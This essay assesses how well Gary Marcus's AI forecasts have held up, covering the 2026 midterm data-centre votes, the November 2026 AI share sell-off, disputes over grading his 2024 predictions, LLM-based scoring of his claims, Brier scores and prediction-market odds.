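The prediction about politics is the clearest success on the list. Marcus expected a growing backlash and wrote that AI would be an election issue for the first time in the 2026 midterms. In November, voters "overwhelmingly backed data center moratoriums", according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. These moratoriums ban building the facilities that run AI models. The votes don't show that AI decided any contest between candidates, but Marcus hadn't predicted that it would.

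He added that Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI because of the backlash. This has no deadline, so it can't fail in 2026. In January he had made a bolder version of the forecast for *Politico Magazine*. According to Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026*, he described a year in which the AI bubble bursts, the public turns against the technology, and Trump's support for AI backfires on him. That describes November well. But it appeared in a collection of fifteen possible "black swan" events, which writers usually choose because they are unlikely.

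### The fall in AI shares

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train and run AI, reached its highest share price ever on 6 October 2026. By 20 November the shares had fallen 47.5%, cutting the company's market value by more than $2.5 trillion.

Investors' worries about the scale of AI spending and tightening credit both contributed to the fall. On 5 November the markets lost $2.5 trillion, by Marcus's figure.

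Anthropic went public on 19 November in the biggest stock-market listing ever, and for a few hours it looked as if the listing might help the market. The shares, priced at $83, rose as high as $115.10 but closed at $88.91 on 20 November, one of the worst days of the sell-off. Nvidia fell 14% that day, after Reuters reported that US regulators were examining its accounting. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.3% and the broader S&P 500 fell 3.7%.

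Nvidia then fell 7% on 25 November, according to ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026). AI shares recovered some ground around the start of December but dropped again on 4 December, amid reports that Nvidia would delay a quarterly filing and that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 and the Nasdaq at 24,187, according to the Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Shares in Oracle, a software company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres, were at their lowest in more than three years.

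Marcus saw the fall as the one he had been predicting since 2023. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) repeated his argument about moats and price wars and added that training and running models cost too much. He said the numbers "sure look like a bubble popping to me". He admitted that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected", and warned that his sense of the market "could once again be wrong". He was more careful here than in August 2024, when he forecast an imminent collapse.

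Three days later he was more confident. Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, described Nvidia as the "bank" that financed the boom. Nvidia had invested in AI companies and in firms that rent out computing power, which then bought Nvidia's chips. He expected Huang's interim successor, Colette Kress, to make fewer of these deals, which would leave the weaker firms short of money. He argued, more fundamentally, that Nvidia can't go on selling chips to companies that make no profit from them. He also thought Anthropic would have trouble selling its shares during a crash. It did not, although many first-day buyers soon lost money.

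Nvidia's revenue for the quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026), and the company raised its forecast for 2027. These results may count against Marcus, but they are weaker evidence if Nvidia was financing some of its own customers, because its sales would then be an unreliable guide to how much those customers can afford. It is still unclear whether they can keep buying without its help.

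The timing depended a good deal on events Marcus had not foreseen. Marcus (2026) wrote of the Huang affair, "None of this was on my bingo card." The scandal can't explain the big fall of 5 November, which came before it. Interest rates probably contributed too. In early December the US government was paying more than 5% to borrow for ten years, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again on 9 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Higher rates tend to hurt companies whose profits are expected far in the future, whether or not their products work.

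It is also too early to call the game over. On 4 December the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq closed within about 2% of their levels on 16 November, the day of that post, so the market had neither collapsed further nor recovered.

### Was 2025 the peak?

Marcus predicted that 2025 would be "known as the year of the peak bubble" and the moment when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. He had in mind the excitement of September 2025, when Oracle's shares rose sharply on a deal with OpenAI. He was right about Oracle, whose shares, by his figures, fell about 61% between then and mid-November 2026.

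For the rest of the industry, the peak came in 2026:

- **Share prices.** Nvidia's record came in October 2026. Even after the sell-off, on 4 December the S&P 500 was about 7% above its level at the end of 2025, and the Nasdaq was about 4% above.
- **Valuations.** In November 2026 Marcus, who thought the price unjustified, wrote that Anthropic had hoped for $2 trillion and would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Even the lower figure is about eight times its valuation in September 2025.
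- **Investment.** Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion.

In October, Marcus described a later high point, May 2026, as "the peak of tokenmaxxing", a fashion for using as much AI as possible. He recalled that people were then talking about a trillion-dollar listing for OpenAI and a two-trillion-dollar one for Anthropic. He notes that OpenAI has since cut its revenue forecast by $20 billion and put off its listing until 2027.

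The best defense of his prediction is that he qualified it. He wrote that valuations "may go up before they fall", and that people would see the autumn of 2025 as "the beginning of the end" only in hindsight. Nvidia's record gives him some support. The size of its losses implies that its value peaked at a little over $5 trillion, and it had first reached $5 trillion in October 2025. A historian might one day say that doubts set in that year. But a peak normally means the highest point, and a forecast that allows prices to keep rising for most of another year is of little use to an investor.

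On the plain reading, the prediction is wrong whatever happens in the rest of December, because prices peaked after 2025. A rate rise, a bad outcome from the accounting investigation or weak sales at OpenAI could still push prices much lower by the end of the month, and that would strengthen Marcus's case that AI was in a bubble.

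## Why do outside graders reach different scores?

Outside graders score Marcus's predictions differently mainly because he leaves important words like "modest" and "massive" undefined, so each grader has to decide what they mean. Graders also disagree about how much credit he deserves for predicting things that were likely anyway.

The seven predictions Marcus tweeted for 2024 are the clearest example of the first problem. He gave himself seven out of seven. In 2025 he asked for a critique from Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, and Habryka gave him 3.25 out of seven.

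### Habryka's marks for 2024

Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two better matched what happened that year. When Marcus predicted a middling amount, such as "modest" adoption, the opposite covered both extremes, in this case almost no adoption or some of the fastest in US history. Habryka then gave each prediction a score between 0 and 1.

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Mark | Habryka's reason |
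|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4 level models | 0.35 | He counted more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Developers competed hard on price, though less than he had expected |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 | Ambiguous but leaning Marcus's way; the leading companies had stayed the same |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
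| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies were rushing to adopt AI |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia made huge profits, and fewer than seven companies took most of the money |

Marcus called this "incredibly uncharitable" and objected to the four lowest marks. The total changes a great deal if he is right about three of them:

- Full credit for the absence of GPT-5 raises it from 3.25 to 4.25.
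- Leaving chipmakers out of the profits raises it to 5.15.
- Counting only adoption that lasts raises it to 6.15.

More than three quarters of the gap between the two men therefore comes from the meaning of three short phrases.

### Which readings fit the wording?

Marcus said that almost everyone had expected GPT-5 soon, and that he had taken a risk by naming it as his yardstick. He has a point, since in January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before January 2025 at 76%, and in May the median forecast for its release was still December 2024.

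But the tweet's main claim was "no massive advance", and it mentioned GPT-5 only in brackets. As one commenter pointed out, Marcus's reading makes the result depend on branding, because OpenAI could have called one of its reasoning models GPT-5. These models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better than GPT-4 at mathematics, science questions and competitive programming. Jessica Taylor, the reviewer of AI forecasts, agreed that "massive" was about right for o1 and o3. Other readers sided with Marcus. One had become steadily more pessimistic about LLMs during 2024, and another thought that reasoning models failed in much the same ways as older ones. There was also some doubt about o3, because the version OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the one it had shown in December. Given these disagreements, half credit for the prediction seems fair.

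Another commenter offered a more precise version, that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through larger-scale training on text as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The commenter thought this would have been fairly clearly correct, but also uncontroversial among the people they knew.

**Profits.** Marcus's tweet predicted modest profits, "split 7–10 ways." It didn't mention chipmakers, which he excluded only when he graded it. But the number matches the "7–10 GPT-4 level models" at the top of the list, so he evidently meant the companies that make models. Even a commenter who rejected his other objections accepted this one. However, Marcus himself reported that most of these companies had lost money, so seven to ten of them can't have shared modest profits. He deserves about half credit here too.

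**Adoption.** Marcus replied that many corporations had tried AI but that "proofs of concept are not adoption". The word "lasting" in his prediction supports him, and Habryka's main evidence was that companies were trying to adopt AI. Other participants cited surveys of actual use. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Census Bureau both found that business use was growing by more than 70% a year, and the consultancy Bain found that the average number of uses in production had doubled in fourteen months. Fast growth from a low base can still leave adoption modest, and nobody could tell at the end of 2024 whether it would last, as Habryka acknowledged. He also accepted that Marcus would have a better case if "modest" described how lasting the adoption was. Leading developers' revenue rose roughly fivefold during 2025, which suggests that many customers stayed, so this prediction deserves about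 half credit at most.

On the number of models, the forecast's wording supports Habryka's grade, because Marcus gave an upper limit. Habryka used Epoch AI's list of models trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4, which is only a rough guide to ability. Marcus said that there had been about two such models when he wrote and that his forecast had surprised people. A commenter replied that many in Habryka's circle had expected dozens by mid-2023, judging by Nvidia's production plans, so Marcus's number seemed low to them. If Marcus was counting companies rather than models, he came very close, since Habryka's list includes eleven companies.

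Giving half credit on the first three disputes and keeping Habryka's other marks brings the total to 4.65. Habryka thought someone could reasonably argue for a total of four, and just possibly five.

### Two thousand claims graded by language models

Seven predictions are a small sample. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Dave Goldblatt (2026) tried to grade nearly everything Marcus had written on Substack since May 2022. He used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 claims from 474 posts and score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. He concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims the evidence could settle, and that his best claims were specific and technical.

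The results varied by subject. In a Hacker News discussion carried by frontpage (2026), Goldblatt said that the models had rated 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of 63 claims about a bubble as contradicted. He added that the evidence was strongest against the claim that deep learning was "hitting a wall", though Marcus had repeated it more and more often. The models graded the bubble claims eight months before the market fall of November 2026. If they graded them again, they might rate fewer as contradicted, but a forecast whose deadline had passed before the fall would still be wrong.

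Other participants doubted that the scores meant much. No person had checked Claude's verdicts, and when Goldblatt invited readers to look for mistakes, one asked why they should do work he had skipped. Another asked what justified the "supported" verdict on a claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and may cause deaths. Goldblatt answered that US safety investigations provided real evidence for the claim, but admitted that the dataset, which stored Claude's verdicts without reasons or sources, showed none.

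Many of the claims were also trivial. One was that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand, presumably about an AI-generated picture. Claims like that raise the share of correct ones without showing whether Marcus understands where AI is going. One participant suggested marking down true claims when Marcus uses them to support a false one. That would matter a good deal for his bubble forecasts, which he bases on his well-supported claims about hallucinations.

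Goldblatt conceded that he had no good answer to the problem of using an LLM to judge claims about LLMs. He also agreed that, without sources, his dataset was closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict". He still thought the overall pattern was informative even if any single verdict was arguable. That is true if the mistakes are random, but if a model is consistently too generous to vague claims, grading two thousand of them won't remove that bias. The difference between subjects is more believable than either percentage, because the same method produced both. People who graded by hand also found that Marcus has been much more accurate about the faults of LLMs than about investors.

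### Why a high hit rate may not show skill

Even if every prediction is graded correctly, the hit rate alone doesn't show whether Marcus is a good forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that getting every question right is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Forecasters need to be compared on the same questions.

The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, at least takes confidence into account. Marcus gave no probabilities, but suppose he had given each of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 a 95% chance. By his own count he had sixteen hits and one miss. Each hit adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and the miss adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the average is:

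(16 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) ÷ 17 ≈ 0.055

A score of 0.055 is close to the perfect score of 0 and well below the 0.25 that someone would get by saying 50% every time. But most of the seventeen are status-quo predictions, which say that a present condition will continue, such as that hallucinations will persist, lawsuits will go on, and radiologists will keep their jobs. Someone who knew little about AI might have done just as well by giving a 95% chance that things would stay much the same.

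Harder questions also make a good forecaster's score look worse. For 2026, Ajeya Cotra of Planned Obsolescence chose an easier and a harder task in each of five categories, such as games and mathematics. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. Even if those probabilities are exactly right, her expected Brier score would be 0.16, almost three times as bad as Marcus's hypothetical 0.055.

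Marcus's defenders can reply that when he forecast continuity, prominent people were predicting the opposite. The market that gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of arriving before 2025 would get a Brier score of about 0.58, where lower is better, while Marcus would get 0.0025 if he had given a 95% chance that it wouldn't arrive. He deserves real credit for that, even though the tweet also allowed for a disappointing GPT-5. He also deserves some for his warning about agents, since Altman was publicly suggesting that they might join the workforce in 2025.

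The reply is weaker for AGI. Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that "just a few months ago the world was rather different", and Musk's AGI forecast for 2025 supports this. But Musk was an outlier even among optimists. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and in 2024 Altman suggested it was about five years away. Both views are compatible with a prediction of no AGI in 2025. When Marcus's list came out, one reader said that people who expected AGI soon would probably agree with most of the items or find them too vague to judge.

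A better test would compare Marcus's forecasts with those of someone who disagrees with him, using the same resolution criteria for both. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025), which forecasts very rapid progress, gives an 85% chance that hallucinations will be roughly a fixed problem by the end of 2028. One way that forecast could be met is if a leading developer shows that its latest model hallucinates about a hundredth as often as GPT-4. Such a model would still hallucinate sometimes, so without an agreed threshold, Marcus could also claim to have been right in predicting that hallucinations would persist.

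### Judging the overall picture

Some critics and admirers judge Marcus's general outlook rather than his individual predictions. On Keen On America, the podcaster Andrew Keen, an admirer, praised Marcus's warnings about the limits of LLMs, OpenAI's finances and the hype about AGI. He called them "eerily accurate" and suggested that 2025 could be described as "the year scripted by Gary Marcus in 2024". Marcus did well on the limits of LLMs and the hype about AGI. He was also right about OpenAI's losses, but Keen didn't mention that the company's valuation kept rising.

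Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, makes the opposite case in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. He says Marcus keeps listing things AI can't do, only for newer models to do them. According to Todd, this happened with GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Marcus then criticized AI for failures of GPT-4o that o1 had already overcome. Todd agrees that scaling will run out eventually but thinks it clearly hasn't yet.

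This criticism is fair, and a yearly score doesn't capture it, because a prediction that errors will persist stays true even when the errors change. A reader who wants to know what AI will be able to do next year needs to know which errors will go away, and Marcus rarely predicts that in his lists. But saying that current systems can't do something doesn't imply that later ones never will, and Marcus has said that AI will presumably overcome all these weaknesses someday.

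Marcus and his critics disagree about what LLMs' errors mean. Marcus thinks they show that LLMs lack a model of the world. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, replies that people don't have a neat world model either, only messy patterns of thought that come close to one when they work well. On Alexander's view, each corrected mistake is a sign of progress towards understanding, while Marcus's view implies that the next model will fail somewhere else. A new model that corrects old mistakes but makes new ones can therefore make both of them more confident.

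### Can prediction markets settle it?

Forecasting platforms can help by letting other people state their odds in advance. Forecasters on Metaculus mostly shared Marcus's doubts about 2027 and made him the clear favourite in his bet with Miles Brundage, but they expected AI to do at least some of the tasks soon afterwards. They gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would be able to turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. A panel will judge the bet, so Marcus won't be grading himself.

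The market on Marcus's predictions for 2029 is less rigorous. The creator of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* called Marcus's grades for 2024 "somewhat debatable" and plans to settle each question by "general consensus" instead. A user who had set up a separate market on the 2026 list suggested more precise criteria, but the creator doubted that these would lead to more correct answers. The creator also saw problems with letting forecasters score themselves, asking an LLM to judge whether LLMs make errors, and polling traders, who have a stake in the result.

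In March 2026 the odds on the nine predictions for 2029 ranged widely:

| Prediction for 2029 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Some occupations that existed in 2025 no longer exist | 90% |
| Specialized models still beat general chatbots in many domains | 87% |
| Human experts still far outclass AI in plenty of jobs | 76% |
| Pure LLMs still hallucinate | 67% |
| Driverless taxis are common, but in under half of major cities | 59% |
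| Pure LLMs still make stupid errors | 50% |
| Profit margins for LLMs are slim | 50% |
| Full-size humanoid home robots are still demos | 32% |
| The US and China are basically tied on LLMs | 22% |

These odds add up to an expected 5.3 correct out of nine, or 59%, far below the 94% Marcus gave himself for his high-confidence predictions in 2025. The market is small and uses play money, so the exact odds deserve little weight. But a lower figure makes sense, because predicting that AI's faults will persist is much riskier over several years than over one.
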